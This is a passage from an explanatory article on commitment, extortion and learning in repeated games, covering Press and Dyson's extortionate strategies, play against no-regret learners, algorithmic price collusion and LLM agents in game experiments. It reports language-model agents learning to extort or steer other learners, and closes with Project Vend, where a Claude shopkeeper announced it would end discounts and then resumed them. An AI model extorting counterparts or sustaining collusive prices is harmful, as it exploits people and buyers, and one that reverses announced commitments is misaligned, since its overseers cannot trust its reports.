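Each driver's best reply is to do the opposite of what the other does. Suppose one driver always goes straight and the other uses fictitious play. If the learner estimates that its opponent will go straight with probability q, it expects 3(1 − q) + q = 3 − 2q from swerving and 5(1 − q) from going straight, so swerving is better once q exceeds 2/3.

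Suppose the learner starts as if it had already seen one swerve and one straight move, and goes straight when its options are equally good. It crashes in rounds 1 and 2 and swerves from round 3 on. After ten rounds, the fixed driver has 8 × 5 = 40 points and the learner has 8. Two such learners would crash or swerve together and earn 9 each, while two fixed drivers would crash every time:

| Ten-round totals | Opponent always goes straight | Opponent learns |
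|---|---|---|
| **Player always goes straight** | 0, 0 | 40, 8 |
| **Player learns** | 8, 40 | 9, 9 |

The choice between committing and learning is therefore another game of chicken. An agent does better by committing to a fixed strategy if its opponent learns, and by learning if its opponent has already committed.

*Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2001) studies agents that negotiate only through their moves. Slides on this work from AT&T Labs-Research include a fixed strategy called "Bully". In a version of chicken where going straight against a swerving driver earned 3.5 points, Bully averaged 3.4 per round against two types of learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, it averaged only 1.2 against the same learners, while "Godfather", a strategy that uses threats to support cooperation, averaged 2.9 against one of them.

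### The value of committing first

The Stackelberg value, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, measures what a player can secure by committing first. One player, the leader, announces a strategy for a single round, and the other player, the follower, chooses a best response. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, define the value as

V = max u(α, b), where b is a best response to α

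Here α is the leader's action or random mixture of actions, b is the follower's reply, and u is the leader's payoff. If the follower has several best responses, the definition uses the one best for the leader. In chicken the leader commits to going straight, so V is 5. In the prisoner's dilemma V is only 1, because the follower's best response to any mixture is to defect.

A random mixture can be worth more than any single action. In this game, the leader chooses the row and its payoff comes first:

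| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up earns the leader one point more than Down whatever the follower does. If the players choose at the same time, they play Up and Left and get 1 point each. If the leader commits to Down, the follower chooses Right and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to playing Down 51 per cent of the time and Up the rest, Right is still the follower's best response, and the leader averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49.

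To keep this advantage, the leader has to ignore its own payoffs from round to round. It would always earn more in the current round by playing Up, but if it did so too often, the follower would switch to Left and both would fall back to 1 point.

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that a leader who can commit in this way does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game. In a repeated game, the leader doesn't have to announce its strategy, because the follower can learn it from the leader's moves. A lecture on reputation from MIT OpenCourseWare gives a related theorem about a patient player who meets a series of short-term opponents. If the patient player always takes the action it would have committed to, its opponents come to expect that action and respond to it, so the player gets close to its Stackelberg payoff.

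### Safe mixtures in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a player can't profit by guiding its opponent towards an outcome that is good for both. A fixed strategy can still protect a player. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each action with probability 1/3 wins, loses and ties equally often on average, whatever the opponent does. The expected payoff is 0 even if the opponent knows the strategy, as long as the moves are truly random.

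The equal mixture keeps the player safe but can't exploit a weak opponent. Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points per round, or 75 points over 300 rounds, while the equal mixture still averages 0. But if the opponent notices and switches to always playing scissors, the player who always chooses paper will lose every round from then on.

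This protection doesn't carry over to games like chicken. In one equilibrium of chicken, both drivers go straight with probability 2/3 and earn an average of 5/3. Against an opponent who always goes straight, the same mixture earns only 1/3, while swerving would earn 1.

### How extortion works

In the prisoner's dilemma, committing to one action or a fixed mixture of actions can't earn a player more than 1 point per round from an opponent that replies with its best action. A player can earn more by committing to a reactive rule. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) found rules, which they call extortionate, that give a player a disproportionate share of the gains from cooperation. An extortioner responds to the last round but never changes its rule, whatever it earns.

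In their worked example, the extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only the opponent defected, 7/26 after only the extortioner defected, and 0 after both defected. These numbers keep the extortioner's surplus, its average payoff above the 1 point from mutual defection, at three times the opponent's surplus. The table shows how they do this:

| Last round | Extortioner's surplus | Opponent's surplus | Extortioner's surplus minus 3 × opponent's | Chance of cooperating next | Change in cooperation |
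|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 22/26 | −4/26 |
| Only opponent defected | −1 | 4 | −13 | 13/26 | −13/26 |
| Only extortioner defected | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column compares the chance of cooperating in the next round with what the extortioner just did, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. In every row, the change is 1/26 of the difference in surplus. Over a long game, the changes must average out to zero because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling. The difference in surplus must therefore also average zero, which gives

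extortioner's average payoff − 1 = 3 × (opponent's average payoff − 1)

The equation holds for every opponent. If the opponent always defects, the extortioner soon does too, and both get 1 point per round. If the opponent always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7/11 of rounds. The opponent then averages 3 × 7/11 = 1.91 points, and the extortioner averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 3.73.

A self-interested learner can increase its own surplus only by increasing the extortioner's by three times as much. If it tries small changes to its strategy and keeps those that raise its score, it moves towards full cooperation and ends up with a quarter of the total surplus. Press and Dyson simulated such learners against an extortioner set to get five times the learner's surplus. In every run the learner ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 points per round to the extortioner's 3.94, though they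 did not prove that this always happens.

An opponent that understands the situation might refuse to cooperate, hoping the extortioner will lower its demand. This works only if the extortioner is willing to change. Against an opponent that merely learns, Press and Dyson advise the extortioner to "go to lunch leaving her fixed strategy mindlessly in place".

Extortion works only on a learner that considers how its moves affect later rounds. A learner with low external regret ignores this effect and soon defects almost all the time, which holds the extortioner to about 1 point per round.

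Agents can discover such strategies by training against learners. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports that agents that took their opponents' learning into account learned to extort simpler learners with strategies similar to Press and Dyson's, but cooperated fully with each other. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language-model agents steered other learning agents towards outcomes that favoured themselves in the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and matching pennies, a two-action zero-sum game.

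### Extortion in populations and against people

Two extortioners who play each other end up with 1 point per round, because each one's surplus above 1 point must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero. This limits how far extortion can spread in a population where players copy successful strategies, because extortioners meet each other more often as more players copy them.

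Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, simulated populations that included extortioners. Extortioners helped large populations escape from constant defection, but players using win-stay lose-shift then displaced them. Extortioners lasted only in populations of about ten players or fewer, where beating one's opponent matters more than earning a high score. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, removed extortioners from their simulations, and average payoffs fell at every population size.

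Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that more generous rules did better in evolving populations in the long run because they cooperate with each other. These rules also fix a relation between the two players' payoffs, but they forgive defection, and the generous player bears the larger share of the loss if the players fall short of mutual cooperation. According to *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012), extortion can be stable if extortioners can recognise each other and avoid extorting one another.

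Extortion can also last when the two players come from separate populations. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated hosts and the faster-adapting symbionts living inside them. The symbionts gained at first, but the hosts eventually evolved extortion and took more than 90 per cent of the surplus. Hilbe and colleagues wrote that the host benefited from being "pigheaded" and refusing to adapt.

A fixed strategy can also defeat an extortioner that adapts. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) identified "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner earns the most by offering an equal split. A player who wants fair terms may therefore do better by keeping a fixed strategy than by learning.

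People often resist extortion even when it costs them money. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 people each play 60 rounds against a computer program using either an extortionate or a generous rule. The participants did not know that they were playing a program. The extortionate programs earned more than their opponents, but less than the generous programs did:

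| Program's rule | Program's average payoff per round (euros) |
|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 0.192 |
| Mildly extortionate | 0.208 |
| Mildly generous | 0.235 |
| Strongly generous | 0.237 |

People cooperated in 34.2 per cent of rounds against extortionate strategies and 67.7 per cent against generous ones, although cooperation was equally profitable against both. Concern for fairness is a more likely explanation than a lack of time to learn that cooperation was profitable. More than half of the participants said that equality had affected their decisions. The generous strategies were also just as complex as the extortionate ones, yet cooperation with them rose from 53 per cent in the first ten rounds to 76 per cent in the last ten.

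Extortion may work better when power is unequal. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) found that people readily extorted each other when they differed in strategic power.

### Playing against learners with low regret

Deng and colleagues asked how much a player can earn against a learner whose external regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. They proved that over T rounds, the player can secure at least

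(V − ε)T − o(T)

Here V is the Stackelberg value, ε is any positive number, and o(T) is a loss that grows more slowly than T. The player needs only a fixed mixture, which is its best commitment adjusted slightly so that the learner has a single best reply. Every other reply then gives the learner a lower average payoff, so a learner with low regret can't choose those replies often.

In the game of chicken, a learner facing a driver who always goes straight loses 1 point per crash compared with swerving. If the learner's regret after 1,000 rounds is 60, it has crashed 60 times. The fixed driver has earned 5 points in each of the other 940 rounds, for a total of 4,700 out of a possible 5,000.

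The proof assumes that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, meaning that no other action or mixture of actions is at least as good against every move. Without this assumption, the player may be unable to make the desired reply strictly better than the alternatives. The player must also know the learner's payoffs to work out the best commitment.

Deng and colleagues also identified conditions under which the player can't average significantly more than V in a long game, even if it reacts to the learner:

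- The two players' payoffs always add up to the same number, as in rock-paper-scissors.
- The learner has only two actions.
- The learner has low swap regret. This is the extra payoff it would have earned by replacing every use of one action with another, with a separate replacement allowed for each action.

Outside these conditions, the player can sometimes earn much more than V. Many standard learning algorithms nearly always choose the action with the highest total payoff so far, and an opponent can plan around this. Deng and colleagues prove it with a game like the following, where the learner chooses the column and its payoff comes second:

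| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value of this game is 0. If the row player chooses Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the row player loses 2 points. If the row player chooses Bottom less often, no response from the learner gives the row player a positive average payoff.

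Suppose the row player chooses Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. After the first half, the learner's running totals are 50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right, so it has been playing Left. Left's total falls to 0 after 50 rounds of Bottom, and the learner then plays Right for the remaining 450 rounds, because Middle's total doesn't get back to 0 until the end. The row player earns 450 × 2 = 900 points, whereas no fixed mixture could have averaged more than 0 per round.

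The learner's external regret is 0, since no single action would have earned more over the whole game. But if it had played Middle whenever it played Right, it would have earned 450 more points. A learner with low swap regret would have made this switch.

The row player in this example follows a schedule and ignores everything the learner does, so an observer might mistake it for an unresponsive agent, although the schedule was designed around the learner's algorithm. Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the best such schedule in general. Two 2026 papers, *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* and *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, continue the research on playing against these learners.

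### High prices without threats

Commitment can also harm people outside the game. Economists usually explain collusion by threats, with each seller keeping its price high because the other would punish a cut. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, showed that prices can stay high even if one seller never reacts to the other.

In the main model, two sellers choose prices up to 1, the most a buyer will pay. The seller with the lower price gets the whole market, and the sellers split it if their prices are equal. If they set their prices just once, at the same time, competition drives prices close to zero, because each gains by slightly undercutting the other. In the repeated version, the first seller uses a learning algorithm with low regret. The second draws its price from the same distribution in every round, whatever the first seller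 does.

Suppose the second seller picks any price between 0 and 1 with equal probability. If the learner charges p, it is cheaper with probability 1 − p and earns an average of p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. The learner therefore settles at 1/2 and earns 0.25 per round. The random seller makes the sale in half the rounds, at an average price of 0.25, and earns 0.125. Buyers pay an average of 0.375.

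A better distribution raises prices further. Suppose the second seller never charges less than 0.37, charges more than any price x between 0.37 and 1 with probability 0.37/x, and charges the maximum of 1 in 37 per cent of rounds. The learner then earns an average of about x × 0.37/x = 0.37 at every price x in this range, so it gains nothing by cutting its price. If the second seller charges the maximum slightly more often, the learner prefers a price just below the maximum. The learner then makes the sale when the second seller charges the maximum, and the second seller makes it at a lower price in the other rounds. Each seller earns about 0.37 per round on average, so buyers pay an average of about 0.74.

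These figures match the numerical results of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, who found average prices above two thirds of the monopoly price. Their general proof guarantees only that prices and both sellers' profits stay above a small fixed share of the monopoly level. The proof applies whenever the second seller earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that if the learner has low swap regret, the second seller can choose a fixed distribution such that neither seller could gain much by switching to any other algorithm. The second seller's strategy still has high external regret, because the learner charges almost 1 and the second seller could earn almost 1 per round, instead of 0.37, by undercutting it slightly. But external regret doesn't account for the learner's response, which would be to lower its price if the second seller undercut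 it every time.

When both sellers use certain common learning algorithms, prices eventually become competitive, so the high prices depend on the second seller's failure to respond. However, the proof puts no practical limit on how long prices take to become competitive. With only 20 possible prices, the bound on the number of rounds contains a factor of 20⁶⁰. The model assumes that buyers purchase the same total amount at any price up to 1 and that no third seller enters the market, so real sellers might find high prices harder to maintain.

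### Telling commitment from failure

A fixed strategy can influence an opponent only if the opponent can observe it and adapt. In the game of chicken, always going straight gains nothing against a script that also always goes straight, or against a driver who has no record of earlier rounds. Random strategies are harder to recognise from a few moves. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, people who used extortionate strategies and cooperated often enough got more cooperation when their partners could see the probabilities behind their moves, not just the moves themselves.

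For commitment to work, the opponent must also adapt in a way that helps the committed player. GPT-5 Nano defected almost constantly in Affonso's prisoner's dilemmas, and the best response to constant defection is to defect. An opponent that learned this would hold the model to 1 point per round, so the benefits of commitment don't justify the model's near-constant defection.

A fixed strategy can also succeed by accident. In the game of chicken, a model that prefers the letter A would look committed to going straight if A stood for that move. To test this, an experimenter could swap the letters, change the payoffs so that going straight is no longer the better move, or tell the model that its opponent can't see past moves. A model that chose its strategy to influence its opponent should follow the payoffs rather than the letters, and should change its play when the opponent can no longer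 respond. A simple script's strategy was chosen by the person who wrote it, so the test is whether that person would choose another script under the new conditions.

The player, or whoever controls it, should also drop the strategy when it stops working, but not too soon. Suppose a driver in chicken gives up after three crashes and swerves from then on. An opponent who knows this can go straight throughout a ten-round game and earn 7 × 5 = 35 points, compared with 10 for always swerving. The driver would then crash three times without ever making the opponent swerve. A sensible compromise is to hold firm for longer than a learner would need to adapt, and then reconsider. Press and Dyson similarly advise an extortioner to watch for signs that a thinking opponent is refusing its demand, and perhaps to reduce it.

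## Prompts, memory and training that make agents respond

An agent can drop a failing strategy only if it notices the failure, finds a better reply and plays it. Researchers have tried to improve these steps by changing the prompt, adding software around the model and training the model further. Some of these changes help greatly in one game but hardly at all in another.

### Predicting before choosing

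GPT-4 could predict an alternating partner in the Battle of the Sexes but kept choosing its own preferred option. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the partner's next move before choosing its own, it began to alternate in round 6. If it chose its preferred option in each of the first five rounds, it earned 3 × 10 = 30 points in those rounds and 7 + 10 + 7 + 10 + 7 = 41 in the rest, for a total of 71. It had earned 50 without the prediction step and would have earned 85 by alternating from the start.

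Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested the idea on a larger scale with the inspection game. An employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses at the same time whether to inspect. The models always played the employee. The equations and scores in the paper imply these payoffs for the employee:

| | Employer inspects | Employer doesn't inspect |
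|---|---|---|
| **Employee works** | 50 | 0 |
| **Employee shirks** | 0 | 50 |

The employer was a program that tracked the employee's choices, accounted for how its own past choices affected the employee's expectations, and added some randomness. A predictable employee does badly against it, while one who tosses a coin is right half the time whatever the employer does, and so averages 25 per round.

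Each game lasted 150 rounds, and the prompt listed the last ten. Sohail and colleagues ran about fifty games per condition, and a hundred for GPT-5. They also had 67 people play the same program. The average payoffs per round were:

| Player | Ordinary prompt | Prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |
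| People | about 27 | not tested |

With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 shirked in almost every round. DeepSeek worked in 1.4 per cent of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8 per cent, and DeepSeek changed its choice less than once per game on average. When they had to make a prediction before choosing, DeepSeek worked in 39.6 per cent of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 46.6 per cent, and both changed their choices often.

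Less predictable play explains much of the improvement. Even with the prediction, Gemini earned less than it would have by tossing a coin, and DeepSeek earned about the same. Gemini's predictions were right less than half the time, and DeepSeek's were no better than chance. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance, and it was also the only one that clearly earned more than 25. Gemini gained 8.2 per round despite its bad predictions because its earlier play had been even easier to exploit.

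It's unclear whether the models themselves turned their predictions into choices. According to the methods section, the model predicts the employer's move and then makes its own choice. But a figure caption says the model was asked for a prediction, which "was then used to select the corresponding rational choice". If the experimenters' code made that selection, the prompt didn't get the models to act on their predictions. The scores fit both descriptions, because an employee who always acts on its prediction wins exactly as often as it predicts correctly, whether the model or the code makes the choice. The three models won 44.8, 50.2 and 55.6 per cent of rounds, in line with how well they predicted.

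The same doubt applies to the learning rules that Sohail and colleagues fitted to the choices. When the models predicted first, fictitious play fitted DeepSeek best, and a more complex rule that also considers how the employee's moves influence the employer fitted the other two best. Code that picks the best reply to a prediction would make any model look more like a belief learner. With the ordinary prompt, simple reinforcement learning fitted DeepSeek best, but a simulated learner with the fitted settings worked in 66 per cent of rounds, while DeepSeek worked in only 1.4 per cent. DeepSeek's near-constant shirking is therefore poor evidence that it was learning from its payoffs.

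### Opponents of different depth

GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, did about as well as people in the inspection game without being asked for a prediction. Sohail and colleagues also tested it in rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned to different depths. The simplest program tended to repeat its own most frequent moves. The next predicted that the player would repeat their most frequent moves, and countered them. The deepest predicted that the player would counter the program's most frequent move, and played the move that beats that counter.

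The best response depends on the program. If the simplest program has mostly played rock, the player should choose paper. If the player has mostly chosen rock, the middle program will tend to play paper, so the player should switch to scissors. If the deepest program has mostly played rock, it predicts that the player will choose paper and plays scissors, so the player should choose rock.

GPT-5 earned more than people against all three programs in 40-round matches. Its average payoff per round rose by 0.057 points with each step in the opponent's depth of reasoning, while people's fell by 0.032. Its choices also fitted the correct depth better than any other against each program, while people's did so reliably only against the simplest one. This analysis of depth excluded the 45 per cent of rounds in which the fitted rule gave no clear answer. Players who adjusted correctly more often did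 not score significantly higher.

The comparison with people was uneven. GPT-5 had no time limit and its prompt listed the last ten rounds, whereas people had three seconds per choice and no written record. People also played against the three programs one after another, while each run of GPT-5 played against only one. The results show that GPT-5 can adjust to an unfamiliar opponent, but not whether it would notice a change of opponent in the middle of a game.

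Asking for a prediction raised DeepSeek's payoff by 7.1 per round in the inspection game, but did not significantly change its overall payoff in rock-paper-scissors. Its payoff did fall less steeply as the programs became deeper, by 0.116 points per step instead of 0.233. Sohail and colleagues suggest that the request was too vague for this task. Predicting a deeper program takes several steps of reasoning, which the request does not spell out.

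### What the history contains

A model can also respond badly because of how its prompt presents the past. In the routing experiments by Goodyear and colleagues, 18 GPT-4o agents chose routes to the same destination for 40 rounds. Some prompts contained the full transcript of the game, including the agent's own earlier answers. Others instead contained a summary of each round's results.

The simpler network had two routes, each costing a driver 210 plus 10 for every driver who chose it. When nine of the 18 drivers take each route, nobody can gain by switching. With full transcripts, only about 15 per cent of the agents took the emptier route in an average round, leaving about fifteen of the 18 on the other. With summaries, about 40 per cent took the emptier route, which is close to an even split.

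The crowding happened because agents responded too much. If every agent sees that one route was emptier in the last round and moves there, that route becomes crowded. Goodyear and colleagues read some of the agents' explanations and report, as an informal observation, that agents given full transcripts often considered only the previous round.

The second network added a free shortcut between the two routes. A driver who used it replaced a road with a fixed cost of 210 by one that cost at most 180, so the shortcut saved at least 30 whatever the others did. The table gives the average number of agents on the shortcut, out of 18:

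| What the agent saw | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and everyone's choices | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoffs and its own choices | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regret and everyone's choices | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regret and its own choices | 17.5 | 17.7 |

Random choice among the three routes would have put six agents on the shortcut, so agents given full transcripts, payoffs and everyone's choices did worse than random. Human participants in an earlier experiment averaged 14.8 on the shortcut. The improvements are large, but these figures measure how well the agents found the best route, not how much they responded to feedback. An agent that ignored all feedback and took the shortcut in every round would also have chosen the best route every time.

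Showing regret also means the agent doesn't have to compare the routes itself, because the software calculates how much the best route would have saved, given what everyone else did. This could do harm when opponents react, because the calculation gives external regret, which always favours defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Telling the model how to play

A more direct remedy is to tell the model how to choose. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, write that most models can follow an explicit order to play the best response to a given payoff formula. They tested agents running on Google's Gemini Pro in two games. In one of them, each agent bids for a share of a resource. With two agents and a resource worth 2 to each of them, the payoff is

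payoff = 2 × own bid / total of both bids − own bid

When the prompt told the agents to maximise their payoff in the current round only, they played best responses and settled at the Nash equilibrium. At that equilibrium, each agent bids 0.5, gets half the resource and keeps 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

When the prompt asked the agents to maximise their total over many rounds, they recognised that the game was repeated but changed their actions very slowly. Their final actions depended on their first moves, which were partly random. Yao and colleagues attribute this to cautious exploration. If the prompt didn't mention the number of rounds, the agents seemed to alternate at random between short-term and long-term play, and their behaviour became unstable.

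Telling an agent to best respond makes it adjust, but can also keep both players at a poor outcome. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource and keeps 0.9. But the best response to a bid of 0.1 is about 0.35, which earns 1.21 in that round. The other agent then raises its bid, and within a few rounds both are back near 0.5.

Yao and colleagues therefore wrote a third prompt, in which they explained that lower bids would help both players and advised the agent to bid low as a signal, match low bids and punish high ones. Two agents given this prompt came close to the best joint outcome. In one game, an agent bid 0.1 while the other bid 0.2, so it earned 2 × 1/3 − 0.1 = 0.57. It kept its bid at 0.1 because it expected the other agent to lower its bid too. Because the prompt supplied the reactive rule, this result is stronger evidence that the model can follow such a rule than that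 it would discover one.

Information about the opponent can change how a model plays, even when the prompt doesn't tell it to play differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 kept defecting after its partner defected once, but when Akata and colleagues told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it cooperated again from round 3. Mutual cooperation gave each player 8 points in their version, and a lone defector got 10. If the partner defected only in round 1, while GPT-4 cooperated, and GPT-4 defected only in round 2, both would score 74 over ten rounds. If GPT-4 had kept defecting, it would have scored 90 and the partner 10. The added sentence helped the partner but lowered GPT-4's score by 16 points, so whether it counts as a repair depends on what the agent's user wants.

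### Keeping several hypotheses about the opponent

The software around a model can also keep track of the opponent. Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026), in *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*, started from an existing method called Hypothetical Mind, in which a language model guesses what rule its opponent is following. Liu and colleagues found that an agent using it could still become stuck in mutual defection with tit-for-tat. They added one module that reviews past choices and another that changes the agent's strategy. Their version works as follows:

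1. The language model reads the history and proposes rules that the opponent might be following, such as "the opponent counters my previous move".
2. The software takes the three hypotheses with the highest scores and asks the model what the opponent would do next under each.
3. After the opponent moves, the software raises the score of each hypothesis that predicted correctly and lowers the others.
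4. The review module calculates how much more the agent would have earned with the best reply to the opponent's actual move.
5. The adaptation module rates possible strategies by their expected payoff against the predicted moves, minus a penalty for regret. It keeps the current strategy if results are good. Otherwise it picks another or asks the model to invent one.

The score V of a hypothesis changes after each prediction by this rule:

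new V = V + 0.3 × (r − V)

Here r is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The agent relies on a hypothesis once V reaches 0.7. If V starts at 0, correct predictions raise it to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76, so the agent begins relying on the hypothesis after four in a row. One mistake lowers V from its maximum of 1 to 0.4, and it then takes two correct predictions in a row to bring V back above 0.7.

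The agent can therefore drop a wrong hypothesis quickly when an opponent changes strategy. The rule is less suitable for opponents that sometimes play at random. A hypothesis that is right in 80 per cent of rounds would be very useful, but its average score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is below the threshold. Most of the scripts in the experiments had no randomness.

Liu and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o, averaging results over five games for each pairing. In rock-paper-scissors, the method scored at least as well as every alternative against all five scripts. Hypothetical Mind alone did about as well against scripts that always played the same move, but worse against those that cycled or copied. Liu and colleagues explain that its agents often predicted the next move correctly but failed to use the prediction consistently, another gap between belief and action. In Colonel Blotto,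 a game in which players divide troops among three battlefields, the full method's lead grew as the number of possible divisions rose from 10 to 28 per player.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the full method scored highest against tit-for-tat, always defect and a script that gives in after one retaliation. Plain GPT-4o, with no opponent model, scored highest against grim trigger and against two other language models, one prompted to be cooperative and one prompted to act like a person. The extra modules had little to improve where steady cooperation was already a good strategy.

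It's also unclear why the method returned to cooperation with tit-for-tat. Liu and colleagues credit the review module, but that module also calculates external regret, which is zero for every defection. Defection also has the higher expected payoff against any predicted move, so the adaptation module should always favour it if it rates single moves by the printed formula. The cooperation may have come from strategies that the language model itself proposed. Removing each module in turn would help test this.

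Liu and colleagues also prove that the method eventually finds a best response if the opponent's strategy doesn't change and the model has proposed the correct hypothesis. They call the result a Nash equilibrium, but a Nash equilibrium requires the opponent to play a best response too. The method should learn to play paper against a script that always plays rock, but the script would then do better by switching to scissors.

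### Training on rewards

Better prompts and extra modules leave the model's weights unchanged, so the model needs the same help in every game. Schmied and colleagues instead trained Gemma 2 to explore better. The model wrote out its reasoning and chose an option in a bandit task, and training then raised the probability of reasoning and choices that had led to high rewards. They used the versions with 2 and 9 billion weights and drew the tasks from a pool of 512 bandits so that the models couldn't memorise which option was best.

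Training reduced regret in both models. With ten options, the smaller model explored less after the first 10,000 updates than it had before training, but after 30,000 the share of options it tried was about 12 percentage points higher than before training. When Schmied and colleagues gave the model an extra point of reward for each new option it tried, that share rose from about 50 to 70 per cent, and regret fell further.

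Training also weakened frequency bias. When the history repeated an action up to ten times, the smaller model chose the most frequent action 70 per cent of the time before training and 35 per cent after. The bias remained strong when the history contained many more repetitions. Without written reasoning, the trained model barely matched an untrained model that reasoned.

Imitation worked even better in the bandit task. Schmied and colleagues recorded 32,000 games played by the UCB algorithm and trained the model to copy them, with or without written reasoning. Both versions reached about the same regret as UCB. But this approach needs an expert to copy, and no general expert exists for games against unknown opponents.

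They also trained the smaller model on tic-tac-toe, scoring a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Its average score rose from 0.15 to 0.75 against a random player, and from −0.95 (losing nearly every game) to 0 (drawing on average) against a strong search program. The model needed a list of the legal moves in its prompt to do well.

These results are for the kinds of task the models trained on. Schmied and colleagues' main experiments don't test whether a model trained on bandits gets better at tic-tac-toe or the prisoner's dilemma. A bandit also never reacts to the player. Their training method could in principle handle an opponent that reacts, because in the bandit tasks it credits each choice with both its immediate reward and the rewards from all later rounds. Against tit-for-tat, defection would then count as a mistake even though it brings a higher reward at first.

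### Training on regret

Other researchers train models to reduce regret directly. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024), Park, Liu and colleagues identified simple sequences of payoffs on which GPT-4 failed to keep its external regret low. They proposed a training objective, regret-loss, that measures the regret of the model's own decisions and doesn't require anyone to label the correct action in each round. They also proved that, for a very simple network, minimising this loss can produce a known no-regret learning algorithm.

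A 2025 follow-up, *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, applies the idea to full language models. The model plays the same task several times, trains on the runs with the lowest regret, and then repeats the cycle. The paper reports gains that carried over to tasks with different lengths, numbers of actions and cover stories. This is wider transfer than in the bandit experiments with Gemma 2, but a new length or cover story is a smaller change than a new game with an opponent that reacts.

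Low external regret is also the wrong target against opponents such as tit-for-tat, because it does not train a model to discover that they would reward cooperation. This training works better when the agent's moves have little effect on what others do.

### Varied opponents and new games

Training against a reactive opponent can still produce an unconditional strategy if the opponent is always the same. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, always cooperating and playing tit-for-tat both earn 30 points, so the training has no reason to prefer the responsive strategy. Suppose instead that half the training opponents play tit-for-tat and half always defect. The average scores are then:

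| Strategy | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 | 12 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 19.5 |

Only a strategy that responds to the opponent does well against both. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, from 2026, reports that sequence models, the broad family of networks that includes language models, learned to respond in this way when trained against a varied set of co-players. They could work out how a partner was playing and best respond within a single game, with no change to their weights. This made them open to extortion, like other learners. But when two such agents each tried to influence the other, the mutual pressure led them to cooperate.

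Practice in several games doesn't guarantee better play in the next one. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, from 2025, some agents played a curriculum of increasingly complex games before a repeated public goods game with punishment. They earned 27.4 per cent less in that game than agents without the preparation. The paper attributes this to "learned pessimism". Defection was the equilibrium in many of the practice games, and the agents carried that lesson into a game where cooperation would have earned them more, applying it to new partners before seeing how those partners would play.

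## Fixed play in deployed agents

Agents now also deal with the same people for weeks or months outside games with fixed rules. In 2025, for example, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because the model repeated mistakes that customers had pointed out, although it readily did much of what they asked.

### The office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the shop's stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit. The testing company Andon Labs restocked the shop and posed as its wholesaler.

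The model offered Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount. One of them pointed out that employees made up 99 per cent of its customers, so the discount applied to nearly every sale. With the discount, an item that cost the shop $2.00 and was priced at $2.50 would bring in only $1.88. The model agreed with the criticism and, after more discussion, announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It also kept charging $3.00 for Coke Zero after a customer noted that the staff fridge next to the shop had it for free.

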